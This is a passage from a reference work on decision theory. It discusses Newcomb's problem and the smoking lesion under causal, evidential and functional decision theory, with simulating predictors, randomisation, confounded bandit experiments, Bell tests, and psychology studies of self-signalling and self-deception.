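Eells's argument for taking both boxes assumed that everyone involved was rational. Neal objects that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, which would leave the predictor with nothing to do and make the problem uninteresting. Much of a real predictor's skill would be in telling which method of deciding each participant was going to use. Decades of disagreement among careful philosophers suggest that people can't work out which method they will use just from knowing that they are generally rational.

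### A predictor that runs the participant's thoughts

Neal doubts that a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy by sorting people into categories. A participant's choice might depend on whether she recalls a particular memory, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. He thinks that to be right 99.99 per cent of the time, the predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate both her thoughts and the room she will be in.

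Predicting a person's choice by copying them may be impossible even in principle. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a physical system, so the prediction depends on whether a less exact copy would make the same decision. Neal suspects that for some people it often would not. A program on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy, but he sets that case aside because Newcomb's problem is about how people should choose.

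Neal argues that if such a simulation is possible, CDT no longer recommends taking both boxes. He assumes functionalism, the view that a system with the right organisation is conscious whatever it is made of. The simulated participant then has experiences just like the real one's. A participant who is deliberating cannot tell whether she is real or simulated, and Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half.

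Her choice has different effects in the two cases. If she is the real participant, the box already has its contents, and taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, the predictor is waiting for her answer, and choosing one box causes it to put in the million for the real participant. The CDT score for one box is therefore higher by

½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,500

The agent doesn't know whether she is deciding before or after the predictor fills the box. With these payoffs, CDT recommends taking one box as long as her credence that she is the simulation is above about 0.1 per cent. This reasoning doesn't involve influence on the past or dependence between abstract functions.

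She must also care what happens to the real participant. A simulated person who cared only about herself would gain nothing by choosing one box, since the predictor will presumably shut her down either way. She should then choose as if she were real, so CDT would again recommend both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who thinks almost identically to the real participant and may be the real participant. That seems a reasonable view of most people, but it adds an assumption about values that wasn't necessary in the original problem.

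This case may also no longer be Newcomb's problem, because participants are supposed to know that they are choosing after the predictor has filled the boxes, and here they don't. Neal accepts that someone could exclude the case for this reason, but they would then have to give up near-perfect predictors altogether. Either way, he thinks the intuitive appeal of taking one box against an almost infallible predictor is no objection to CDT.

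FDT and CDT agree about the conscious simulation but can still disagree about other accurate models. Yudkowsky and Soares say the predictor could represent the agent with a simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper. Fiona, who follows FDT, takes one box in all of these cases if the representation is accurate enough. A follower of CDT has no reason to suspect that she is a set of notes, so she would take both boxes if the predictor used notes. Neal says that a simulation without experiences, however detailed, should be treated like a forecast from categories, so the agent should take both boxes.

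### Where the common factor enters

These cases can be classified by where the correlation enters the path that leads to the act. An agent has desires and a way of reasoning, which lead to a decision, which leads to a movement. A common cause can act at any of these stages. In the smoking lesion, the gene is at the top:

cancer ← gene → desires or reasoning → decision → act

In Newcomb's problem with an accurate model, the path divides lower down:

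forecast ← reasoning → decision → act

Decision theories can be classified similarly, by the point on the path that the agent imagines changing when she compares her options. A follower of CDT imagines changing the act. The act causes neither the cancer nor the forecast, so she smokes and takes both boxes. A follower of FDT imagines changing the output of her reasoning, which would change the forecast but not the gene. To get EDT's advice about smoking, the agent would have to imagine changing her genes, which seems too far from anything she could be deciding.

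Someone could think that taking both boxes is the rational act and that a tendency to take one box is the rational character to have, and see no conflict between the two. On that view, part of the dispute arises because people use "rational" to assess both acts and character.

Cases that combine a predictor with a lesion can test the classification. Suppose a predictor studies each person's reasoning and implants the lesion in people it expects to smoke, and nobody is born with it. Of 1,000 people, 380 go on to smoke, and 240 of those have received the lesion. The predictor has also mistakenly implanted it in 60 of the 620 who abstain. The lesion still causes cancer but has no effect on smoking.

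These are the numbers from the running example, so EDT still scores smoking at −23.4 and abstaining at −9.4. CDT's scores are also unchanged, since the surgery is over by the time anyone chooses. Only FDT's advice changes. If the predictor's accuracy comes entirely from modelling how people reason, FDT now gives the same scores as EDT and recommends abstaining. So FDT permits smoking in the running example because the lesion was there regardless of how the agent would decide, not simply because there was a lesion.

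In the reverse case, a predictor controls the choice, interfering with the agent's decision to make its forecast come true. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) argues that cases of genetic influence are equivalent to this case, not to cases of real prediction. According to the paper, causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, disagree only when the predictor really predicts.

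Suppose the predictor tosses a coin and puts the million in the box if it lands heads. At the last moment, it takes control of 80 per cent of participants and makes their hands take one box after heads and both after tails. The other 20 per cent do as they decided, with half deciding on one box and half on both. The forecast matches the act 90 per cent of the time, so scoring the acts by EDT's formula gives the usual $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. But a participant's decision is independent of the coin. If she scores decisions instead, as Ahmed proposed for smokers who may fail to do what they decide, deciding on both boxes is better by $200, which is the extra $1,000 multiplied by the 20 per cent chance that her decision takes effect. CDT and FDT give the same result.

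This supports the paper's claim when the predictor interferes with her act, but it is less clear that the claim holds when the predictor interferes with her reasoning. If the predictor made her find the argument for one box convincing after heads, her decision would itself be evidence that the million is there, and EDT would recommend one box. FDT would still recommend both, since the coin determined the contents regardless of her reasoning. Neal's lesion also interferes with reasoning, because it affects the decision rule.

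A predictor can also combine forecasting with control. Suppose one correctly forecasts 70 per cent of participants from a model of their reasoning, fills the boxes accordingly, and then takes control of two-thirds of the people who are about to prove it wrong. Its success rate is also 90 per cent. Under FDT, only the unaided 70 per cent gives the agent a reason to take one box, but that is enough, because the output "one box" is worth about $700,000 and "both boxes" about $301,000. If the unaided rate were 50 per cent, she should take both, yet the published success rate could still be 90 per cent. A participant who knew only the published rate could therefore apply EDT's formula to the acts but would not know what FDT advised.

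### How much likeness makes a model

FDT therefore relies on a distinction between modelling an agent's procedure and observing a symptom of it. The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have objected that this distinction is too vague for FDT to rely on so heavily.

Neal's predictors show how gradually reading a symptom can turn into simulating the agent. Cassandra asked a single question. A predictor that used 20 yes-or-no characteristics would have more than a million categories. It could add details of brain anatomy, down to the strength of individual connections, until it needed something like a simulation to use them all. A predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts is running her procedure, unlike one that reads a single symptom, but no step between the two looks important enough to change the right answer from taking two boxes to taking one.

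The same difficulty arises even for a simple predictor that relies on group statistics, because the people in the group also reason. Suppose that Cassandra forecasts, for every philosophy student, whatever most of them would choose, and that a tenth of the students reason so much like the new student that their choices depend on the same procedure as hers. The new student thinks that every proportion of one-boxers among the rest is equally likely. If her procedure's output is "one box", there is a 56 per cent chance that one-boxers are in the majority. If it is "both boxes", the chance is 44 per cent. The difference is worth about $111,000 to her, so under FDT she should take one box even though Cassandra knows nothing about her except her subject.

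If nobody else shared her procedure, she should take both. Under these assumptions, the advice changes when about one student in 1,000 shares her procedure. No two people reason exactly alike, so sharing a procedure must mean reasoning similarly enough, and she needs to know how similar is enough.

One reply is that the dependence can be a matter of degree. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the connection between act and forecast without eliminating it, just as one calculator's display remains a good guide to another's despite a slight risk of malfunction. An agent who is unsure whether the predictor models her can also put a probability on it. With the usual prizes, if a real model would be 99 per cent accurate and the forecast would otherwise be unrelated to her reasoning, FDT favours one box once that probability is above about 0.1 per cent. She therefore seldom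 needs to settle exactly what counts as modelling her. If the opaque box might hold only $10,000, the threshold rises to about 10 per cent and the question matters more.

This works well when she doesn't know how the predictor works, but less well when she knows every detail and still can't say whether the process counts as a model of her, because there may be no further fact for her to assign a probability to.

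Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for constructing the graph their formula requires, which shows what depends on the output of the agent's procedure. If a procedure always gives a certain output for a certain input, any other output is logically impossible, so the agent has to reason about what would follow from an impossibility. They consider this a technical problem. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may turn out to be necessarily true, and ordinary people can often tell when someone is predicting them.

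Those examples make it plausible that people can recognise clear cases, but the objection concerns unclear ones. Causal graphs have unclear cases too, though experiments can often settle them. Researchers can assign people to smoke or abstain and see whether the cancer rate changes, whereas they can't assign a different output to a fixed function and see whether the forecast changes. They could test the predictor on people who reason in slightly different ways and measure how closely its forecasts follow the differences. This sensitivity is probably the best available guide to whether the predictor models anyone. But the agent would still have to decide how much sensitivity is enough to count as modelling, and FDT as it stands does not specify this.

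## What would make an influence escapable

An agent might be able to avoid the question of what counts as modelling her. If she could stop her choice from being evidence of the forecast before she made it, she wouldn't need to know how the predictor worked. The smoker could likewise try to stop her choice from being evidence of her gene.

Philosophers have no settled name for influences that allow this, so the definition that follows is this reference's own. An influence on a choice is escapable if some step open to the agent leaves the hidden factor equally probable whichever act follows, given everything she then knows. For any two acts A and B,

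P(factor | A & all she then knows) = P(factor | B & all she then knows)

A blood test would satisfy this equation, but the smoker has no access to one.

The equation compares the acts with each other, so a step can satisfy it and still be bad news, as noticing the craving is for the smoker. The factor may also still influence the choice as strongly as before.

Willingness to take a step that would escape the influence may be correlated with the hidden cause. Suppose that 60 per cent of carriers and 30 per cent of non-carriers would agree to let a coin decide whether they smoke. Of 1,000 people, 300 of them carriers, 390 would agree, and 180 of those carry the gene. A woman who agrees should raise her credence that she has the gene from 30 to 46 per cent. The result of the toss gives her no further evidence, so the influence is escapable even though agreeing to the toss is evidence that she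 has the gene.

If a factor influences a choice only through an inclination, the agent can escape that influence by noticing the inclination, as the tickle defence claims. The agent can also do more than notice it.

### Acting against an inclination

Smoking is better than abstaining by 10 points for carriers and non-carriers alike, so the smoker should prefer the same act whether or not she knows about her craving. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, devised a case in which the agent can tell from an inclination which option is better.

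A casino has two slot machines. It has discovered that a player's choice between them depends on whether the player is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Each condition holds half the time, and the players don't know that either affects them. The machines have sensors that detect drunkenness, and the casino has programmed them to pay out as follows.

| Player and lights | Machine the player favours | Win rate on first machine | Win rate on second machine |
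|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | First | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Second | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Second | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | First | 20% | 40% |

Players who follow their inclinations win 10 or 20 per cent of the time, for an average of 15. The law requires a win rate of at least 30 per cent. To check compliance, a state inspector pays players to use a machine he picks at random. They win exactly 30 per cent of the time on each machine, and the casino passes. A player who always went against his inclination would win 50 or 40 per cent of the time, for an average of 45.

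A gambler who didn't have the payout table could still work out the last figure. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, point out that a machine's win rate under random assignment is an average over people with different inclinations:

win rate on x = Σ P(inclined to i) × (win rate on x among people inclined to i)

Half of the people the inspector sends to the first machine wanted to play it anyway, and they win 15 per cent of the time. The other half must win 45 per cent of the time to bring the average up to 30 per cent.

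Neither the 15 nor the 30 per cent helps the gambler choose on its own, because each is the same for both machines. Standard learning programs, which try each machine and estimate how well it pays, therefore did no better than chance. Bareinboim and colleagues instead had their program note which machine it was inclined to play, then choose the one that pays best for players with that inclination. Over 1,000 plays, a standard program won about 150 fewer times than a player who could see the hidden conditions would expect to win, while the new program won about one fewer.

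In another of their examples, people who choose the first machine win 40 per cent of the time and people who choose the second win 15 per cent. But when the machines are assigned at random, people win slightly more often on the second, at 37.5 per cent against 35. The best plan is again to do the opposite of what one is inclined to do, which wins 45 per cent of the time.

The casino complicates the advice to treat one's choice as an intervention. An agent who considers only how the machines pay when something outside the causal system picks between them will get the inspector's figures, which are the same for every machine in the first casino. She does better if she takes her inclination into account and then treats what she does next as the intervention.

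The gambler can escape the casino's influence if his final choice depends only on his inclination and on a rule he would follow drunk or sober. If he is inclined to play the first machine, he is either sober with the lights off or drunk with them blinking, and the two are equally likely. He doesn't find out which, but his final choice gives him no further evidence about it. He also doesn't need to know that drink and lights are involved. Forney and colleagues treat the inclination, which they call "intent", as a proxy for whatever hidden factors produced it.

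With more than two options, someone who knows to resist an inclination still has to learn which alternative to choose. Forney and colleagues describe a casino with four machines, where players win 20 per cent of the time if they follow their inclinations and 40 per cent if they are assigned a machine at random. Switching at random to one of the other three machines wins about 47 per cent of the time, but for each inclination there is one machine that pays out 60 per cent of the time. To find it, a gambler has to stop before each play, record which machine he was about to use, and try all four over many plays until he learns how often each one pays out for each inclination.

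### Who does the overriding

*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) illustrates the assumptions behind this method. In its example, road conditions affect both which way a driver, Doc, turns the wheel and whether he crashes. Rob, a computer in the wheel, senses Doc's decision and can change it. Rob can use the decision as evidence about the road if it senses the decision accurately and the road doesn't change before it acts.

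The gambler has to be both Doc and Rob, which calls for a further assumption, because whatever produced his inclination may also affect how he reconsiders it. Suppose sober players always manage to go against their inclinations, but drunk players manage it only half the time. A player who sticks with his first choice can be certain he is drunk, while one who switches should be 67 per cent confident that he is sober. So the gambler hasn't escaped the influence, but he should still try to switch, because players who switch win 47 per cent of the time and those who stick win 20 per cent.

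The smoker would have more reason than the gambler to worry about this kind of correlation. Switching machines pays better whether the gambler is drunk or sober, so his choice doesn't depend on what it reveals. A smoker who follows EDT abstains because of what abstaining reveals, so a gene that weakens self-control can still change the advice she gets.

Acting against an inclination also fails if the factor responds to the final choice. A casino that could foresee which players would switch machines would lower the payout on the machine they switched to. Acting against an inclination would also fail against the predictor Stern describes, which tracks whether people follow through on their inclinations.

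Escaping an influence can be a disadvantage. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns programs that learn from rewards, gives an example with two variables that a program can set. A hidden coin toss helps determine the reward, and it also influences the second variable unless the program sets that variable itself. A program that sets the second variable wins at most 75 per cent of the time, because it can't see the coin. If it sets only the first variable, and chooses the right value, it wins every time, because the coin's influence gives the second variable the winning value.

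### Letting a coin decide

The smoker could leave her decision to a fair coin, smoking if it lands heads and abstaining if it lands tails. If all 1,000 people in the running example did this, about 500 would smoke and 500 would abstain, and about 150 people in each group would carry the gene. Her credence that she has the gene is therefore 30 per cent whether she smokes or abstains, provided that carriers and non-carriers are equally willing to toss the coin.

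She doesn't need to know what she craves or how the gene works. Bareinboim and colleagues note that this was Fisher's reason for assigning treatments at random in experiments, since randomization removes the influence of factors that nobody has measured. Fisher also proposed the smoking gene, and his method would break its connection with smoking.

The coin gives her this independence only if she obeys it. Once she has tossed it, smoking scores −8.5 and abstaining −18.5 under EDT, as under CDT, so she has a reason to smoke even if it lands tails. But if she ignores the coin, her own decision, which the gene may affect, determines the act. Suppose that half of the carriers who get tails smoke anyway, while non-carriers always obey. A woman who gets tails and smokes can then be certain that she has the gene, while one who gets tails and abstains should put the probability at 18 per cent. To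 prevent this, she could ask a friend to toss the coin and either hand over the cigarettes or throw them away.

A follower of EDT wouldn't ask for a fair coin. Tossing one has an expected score of −13.5, halfway between −8.5 and −18.5, while abstaining scores −9.4. She does better to abstain and leave her choice correlated with the gene, so that abstaining is good news about whether she has it.

A weighted coin gives a stranger result. If it makes her smoke with probability q, its score is

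−18.5 + 10q

which is higher than −9.4 once q is above about 91 per cent. So EDT would have her use a device that makes her smoke 95 per cent of the time, for a score of −9.0, while advising her not to smoke outright, which scores −23.4. This looks absurd, but the calculation assumes that people with and without the gene are equally willing to use the device. Someone who chose a 95 per cent device would presumably be keen to smoke. Choosing it could then be evidence of the gene in much the same way as smoking is, and the population figures don't reveal how strong that evidence would be. The coin removes the evidence from her act, but some of it may return in her choice of coin.

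### Random choices and predictors

Nozick anticipated that participants in Newcomb's problem might toss coins and, as Neal reports, stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the participant randomises. Randomising is then an escape that costs the participant almost everything she hoped to win. If the predictor reliably foresees the coin toss, she can be nearly certain that the opaque box is empty however the coin lands, and that she will leave with $1,000 or nothing.

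Neal finds the rule unmotivated. He compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating, and points out that people often randomise in games. But if participants can randomise freely, a predictor with an excellent record may still not be presenting them with Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it.

In his example, half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can't foresee how any individual's randomising will turn out, but it can always tell which group someone is in. It predicts one box for everyone in the first group and two for everyone in the second. It is right about 80 per cent of the people who take one box and 80 per cent of those who take two.

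A participant who has settled on a 0.8 probability of taking one box can work out that the predictor forecast one box, so the million is there whatever she does. The forecast will be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of being right overall. Using only the published record, EDT would assign an expected payoff of 800,000 to taking one box and 201,000 to taking both. Given what she knows about herself, the payoffs are 1,000,000 and 1,001,000, so she has escaped the influence and should hope to take both.

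She hasn't escaped the influence at the earlier point where she chooses her probability. If the choice is between 0.8 and 0.2, EDT values them at $1,000,200 and $800, because people who settle on 0.8 find the million. CDT favours 0.2 by $600, since the contents of the box are already fixed and 0.2 gives her a better chance of the extra $1,000. So the two theories conflict over the probability as they did over the boxes.

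The same happens under a rule that Neal attributes to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The predictor works out the participant's probability p of taking one box and puts in the million with probability p. For any given p, the participant's randomised choice is independent of what is in the box. But EDT recommends setting p to 1, and CDT setting it to 0.

All of this requires a random device whose result the predictor can't foresee. Neal imagines a participant who decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know the answer until she does the sum, so the choice is effectively random to her. But a predictor that simulated her thoughts might do the same sum, and then her act would still be evidence of the forecast. A detailed enough simulation might even include the coins in the room, so flipping one might not help either.

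Leslie (1991) described a version in which randomising has already failed. The narrator has faced the two boxes 20,000 times, and has often decided at the last moment and as randomly as he could. Each time, the opaque box has contained a message from "Professor Laplace", who had predicted his choice correctly. He can't regard a random choice as uninformative, because the predictor has been right about random choices too. Price would take such a record as a sign that the choice affects the contents of the box.

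Neal also argues that randomising can raise the participant's expected winnings when the predictor relies on several somewhat unreliable simulations, though the gain may be very small. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and the participant and each simulation randomise separately with the same probability. Her best plan is then to take both boxes about one time in 6,000, which adds about eight cents to her expected winnings.

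### Independent choices in physics

Physicists need a similar independence for Bell tests, which measure pairs of entangled particles in separate places. Local realism is the view that the particles' properties exist before anyone measures them and that no influence travels faster than light. If it is true, the results can be correlated only up to a certain limit. The limit also depends on assuming that the choice of what to measure is independent of any hidden variables that determine the results. *Violation of local realism with freedom of choice* (2008) describes this assumption as just as crucial as the other two. Physical devices usually make the choice, but hidden variables might influence those devices too. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, therefore used 97 million choices that about 100,000 volunteers made in a video game, and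 the results of their 13 experiments strongly contradicted local realism. The volunteers entered 0 more often than 1 and switched between the two about 64 per cent of the time, rather than half, but such patterns don't in themselves spoil the test, which requires only that the choices be independent of the hidden variables. *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars* (2018) reports a test that used light from distant quasars to choose what to measure, so that a common cause would have to lie very far in the past.

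Neither method proves independence. *Experimental test of measurement dependent local Bell inequality with human free will* (2018), a report on one of the experiments with volunteers, accepts that nobody can close this gap perfectly and measures how strongly hidden variables would have to constrain people's choices to explain the results. *A Kantian Solution for the Freedom of Choice Loophole in Bell Experiments* (2020) argues that preferring human choices to physical devices requires strong assumptions, including that human choices lie outside the ordinary causal order. The smoker who flips a coin also makes an assumption, but a much safer one, because she has no reason to think that her genes affect how it lands.

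Cavalcanti (2009) argues in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* that CDT builds in a similar independence. It gives each hidden state a weight that doesn't vary with the act, just as a local hidden-variable theory gives hidden variables probabilities that don't vary with the measurement settings. Cavalcanti argues that a follower of CDT who gives any credence to certain causal explanations of quantum phenomena should bet against quantum mechanics in some feasible games, whatever evidence she has seen. She could avoid this by giving those explanations no credence at all, but that seems a demanding requirement for placing a bet.

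### Which steps work against which influences

The table applies the definition to two kinds of gene and two kinds of predictor. A verdict marked "argued" follows, under the stated conditions, from the arguments and calculations above or in earlier sections. A verdict marked "open" depends on something the usual stories leave out.

| | Noticing the inclination | Acting against it | Tossing a coin and obeying it |
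|---|---|---|---|
| Gene that works through desire | Argued: works if she knows the desire and the gene has no other route | Argued: works on the same conditions, but gains her nothing extra | Argued: works |
| Gene that works through the decision rule | Argued: fails if she doesn't yet know which rule she will follow | Open: the gene may affect whether she overrules herself | Argued: works, though agreeing to toss may itself be news |
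| Predictor that uses categories | Open: people in her category may be unusually likely or unlikely to change their minds | Open: for the same reason | Argued: works |
| Predictor that simulates her | Argued: fails, because the simulation has the same inclination and the forecast follows its final choice | Argued: fails, because the simulation also acts against it | Open: the simulation may or may not reproduce the toss |

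In Neal's version of the lesion, a woman might notice that she is reasoning like a follower of CDT and is about to smoke, put her credence that she has the gene at 63 per cent, and then abstain anyway. If carriers and non-carriers are equally ready to overrule their own reasoning, her credence should stay at 63 per cent and she has escaped the gene's influence. If carriers find it harder, abstaining is still evidence that she lacks the gene. Neal's story doesn't settle which is true.

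With a predictor that uses categories, the participant's inclination is evidence about how people in her category are inclined. If people change their minds equally often in every category, her final choice adds nothing to that evidence. But if they do so more often in some categories than in others, her final choice is also evidence about her category, whether she follows her inclination or resists it. The effect might be slight, but with the usual prizes it can still be enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

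Whether a coin toss would defeat a simulating predictor depends on how much of the room the predictor simulates and how precisely. A participant would have to find out how often the predictor had been right about earlier participants who tossed coins, since thinking harder about her own choice wouldn't settle the question.

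## How people treat their own choices: the experiments

To notice an inclination and act against it, an agent must know what she is inclined to do and what she is doing about it. Psychologists have tested this self-knowledge in ordinary people by studying how they choose when an act seems to be a sign of something important but has no effect on it. In some experiments people tried to produce the good sign, while in others they ignored the correlation, as CDT advises.

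### Cold water and healthy hearts

The best-known experiment is by Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*. Each of 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water until the pain became intolerable. The experimenters then told them about an inborn heart condition that shortens life, and said that doctors could diagnose it from how exercise changes a person's tolerance to cold. Some students heard that a bad heart increases tolerance after exercise, and others heard the opposite. All the students then exercised and put their arms back in the water.

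The heart condition was fictitious, but a student who believed in it was in much the same position as the smoker. She believed that an unseen condition affected both how long she could bear the water and how long she would live, and that keeping her arm in the water would not improve her heart. Yet *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) reports that the majority changed their times in the direction that meant good news. Exercise alone can't explain this, because it would have changed both groups' times in the same direction.

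Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, reports that most of the students denied trying to change their times. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of these students sincerely believed they had not tried, but also unconsciously believed that they had. Mele accepts that they tried but sees no need to assume the unconscious belief. In his view, a student's desire for a healthy heart and her belief that a longer time would be evidence of one are enough to make her hold on. Mele compares her to a woman who enrols in law school to win her parents' love but thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that the students manufactured evidence rather than just interpreting it in a biased way, so something in them must have registered the difference between their natural and altered times.

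This dispute bears on how much self-knowledge the tickle defence can assume. Huttegger suggested that an agent may have access to her attitudes through unconscious beliefs about them. On Quattrone and Tversky's account, the students who denied trying had roughly that kind of access to what they were doing, while on Mele's they had none. The shifted times and the denials fit both accounts.

The students did have something like a tickle, though. If the heart condition changed how long they could bear the water, it presumably changed how much the water hurt, and they could feel that. A student who paid close attention to the pain would already have most of the evidence about her heart, and enduring it for another ten seconds would add little. Mele suggests that the wish for good news may have drawn some students' attention away from cues such as the intensity of the pain. An agent may therefore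 fail to notice her tickle because she has a motive not to, which is a harder problem for the defence than ordinary inattention.

### Evidence or reassurance

The students' behaviour doesn't show that they were following EDT, because EDT gives a fully self-aware student no reason to stay in longer. The experimenters told her how the heart condition affects tolerance of cold, but not how long people with good and bad hearts stay in when they are trying to get a good result. Like Price's chocolate lover, she has no statistics for people who act for her reason. Her longer time is good news only if she doesn't realise that she stayed in to get a good result.

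Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe the behaviour with a model they call self-signalling, which the second author first developed with Ronit Bodner. A person has some characteristic θ that matters to her and that she can't discover by introspection. Her total utility from an act x is

V(x) = u(x, θ₀) + λ Σ v(θ) × P(θ | x)

Here θ₀ is the true value of the characteristic, u is the ordinary pleasure or discomfort of the act, v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to learn that the characteristic has value θ, and λ is the weight she gives to that feeling. Like the EDT formula, this one uses a conditional probability, but v measures relief or anxiety, whereas the EDT formula would use the value of having a healthy heart.

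Staying in the water can cause relief, so a follower of CDT can also count that relief as a reason to stay in. Suppose ten more seconds of cold lower a student's utility by 2 points and the relief would raise it by 5. Under CDT she should stay in, provided that the relief will really come. The cold-water experiment doesn't distinguish students who treated a sign as a reason from students who wanted to stop worrying.

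### Voting as a sign

In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election. The following details come from Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an old set of student notes that carries a warning about its accuracy. The experimenters asked the students to imagine supporting one of two parties, each with four million supporters, in a country that also had four million independents. On one theory, supporters of the two parties turn out at equal rates and the independents decide the result. On the other, the independents split evenly, and the party that gets more of its supporters to the polls wins.

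One vote has the same tiny effect on the result under both theories, but more students said they would vote when they had heard that turnout among supporters would be decisive.

EDT could explain the difference. Suppose a student treats her own decision as a sample of what like-minded people will do, and puts her party's chance of winning at 55 per cent if she votes and 45 per cent if she stays at home. She should then vote if a win is worth more than ten times the trouble of voting. If the independents decide the result, her decision is not evidence of who will win, so she no longer has this reason to vote.

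But the students may have reasoned causally from a false belief. Quattrone and Tversky describe the turnout theory as letting people imagine they could induce others to vote. According to Wikisum, students who heard that theory were also more likely to think their decision would affect other supporters. Anyone who believes that should vote under CDT as well. The notes also include the fair objection that people may not behave at a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire.

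### Denying the effort

Thirty years later, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman's *Effort denial in self-deception* (2014) returned to pain tolerance with a different cover story. The women in the first experiment believed that their tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. They changed their tolerance in the favourable direction, but their judgements of how hard they had tried shifted in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where people searched for hidden pictures and believed that success was a sign of self-control.

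Fernbach and colleagues explain this by supposing that people divide their belief about what caused an action between their own free choice and factors outside their conscious control. Because people aren't sure how much each contributed, they can shift belief towards whichever one suits them.

Some invented figures show how much difference this could make. Suppose a woman lasts longer than she did before. If her body alone produced the change, she should be 80 per cent confident that her skin will stay good, and if she produced it by effort, she should stay at the 50 per cent she started with. If q is her credence that it was effort, her overall credence in good skin is

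0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q

An honest q of 90 per cent gives her 53 per cent, but if she convinces herself that q is only 20 per cent, the same performance gives her 74 per cent.

This kind of self-deception needs some room for doubt about where the act came from. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) reached this conclusion in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, after four experiments in which people tracked a moving dot. They hypothesized that people can intervene and yet choose to view what they did as an observation, but only when the situation is imprecise enough to allow both descriptions.

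Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also looked at statements as signs. They had people repeatedly judge their own performance in a competitive categorisation task. The judgements could affect how likely people thought they were to win, but couldn't improve their performance. Financial incentives reliably produced self-deceptive judgements and influenced how much people deceived themselves. Confidence was highest among those who deceived themselves moderately, presumably without being aware of it. This fits the researchers' prediction that people who know they are deceiving themselves will find their own statements less convincing.

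### Choosing by causal structure

Two of the same psychologists, Sloman and Hagmayer, reported the opposite finding in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006). They proposed that people deliberate by using a simplified causal model and imagining an intervention in it. On this account, people should disregard the correlation between an act and a hidden common cause.

To test whether people treat their own choices as independent of a hidden common cause, an experiment can keep the statistics the same and change only the causal explanation. One group might learn that an act and a good outcome go together because the act produces the outcome, and another that some third factor produces both. Anyone who applies EDT to the statistics alone should make the same choice in both cases. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, by Hagmayer and Sloman, reports four experiments.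 In the first two, participants instead chose according to the causal structure. In the other two, they treated choices much as they treated interventions.

People who choose this way do what CDT recommends, but their choices alone don't show whether they think the act is no evidence about the hidden factor or accept that it is evidence and disregard it. Their probability judgements can show which. Saito and Shimazaki, in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, designed a test of Hagmayer and Sloman's theory in which participants estimated probabilities after a deliberate choice, an intervention and an observation. In the running example, the correct answers are 30 per cent after an intervention and 63 per cent after observing someone smoke. A participant's answer for her own deliberate choice then shows whether she treats it more like an intervention or an observation. Hagmayer and Sloman's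 last two experiments suggest that people treat it like an intervention.

These results support the psychological claim that agents see themselves as intervening, which Pearl took to be common sense, but not the claim that agents are right to see themselves that way.

### Newcomb's problem outside philosophy

Experiments on Newcomb's problem fit neither pattern neatly. In a 1974 *Scientific American* reader poll and a small controlled study in 1979, most people took one box. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suspected that people in the earlier study had imagined their choice affecting the past, so in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) they replaced the mysterious predictor with a fictitious computer program that worked from a database. Most people still took one box.

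*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews these results and adds two online experiments. Participants imagined a game show on which they could take or refuse $1,000. A machine that had made two million predictions without an error had already put $1,000,000 in their bank accounts if it had predicted that they would refuse.

| Study | People counted | Share taking one box, or refusing the $1,000 |
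|---|---|---|
| Magazine readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| Controlled study, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| First online experiment | 99 | 85% |
| Second online experiment | 92 | 34% |

The stories in the two online experiments differed by one sentence, which told participants in the second that the machine had collected information about them before the show and used it to make the prediction. These participants also had to answer four questions about the payoffs, including what would happen if the machine were wrong. The first group answered only two, both about cases where it was right. The paper gives more weight to the questions than to the sentence, because Shafir and Tversky described their computer program similarly and most of their participants still took one box.

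That explanation is plausible but far from certain, because the two experiments also recruited people through different websites. Each excluded about 71 per cent of its participants for failing attention checks or getting any comprehension question wrong, and those who remained may reason differently from those excluded. Shafir and Tversky's 65 per cent is also imprecise. With a sample of 40, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about half to four-fifths.

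It is also unclear why people one-box. Shafir and Tversky attributed the choice to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the contents of the box without believing that they can. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests a milder explanation, that people treat any extremely strong correlation as if it were causal. Neither explanation describes a follower of EDT, who would take one box while knowing that the choice doesn't affect its contents.

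Shafir and Tversky also found that players of a Prisoners' Dilemma cooperated more often when they didn't know what the other player had done. EDT could recommend this pattern, because once a player knows the other's move, her own is no longer evidence of it, just as smoking is no longer evidence of the gene after a blood test. Shafir and Tversky instead attributed the pattern to a failure to think through each possibility in turn. The choices alone don't favour either explanation.

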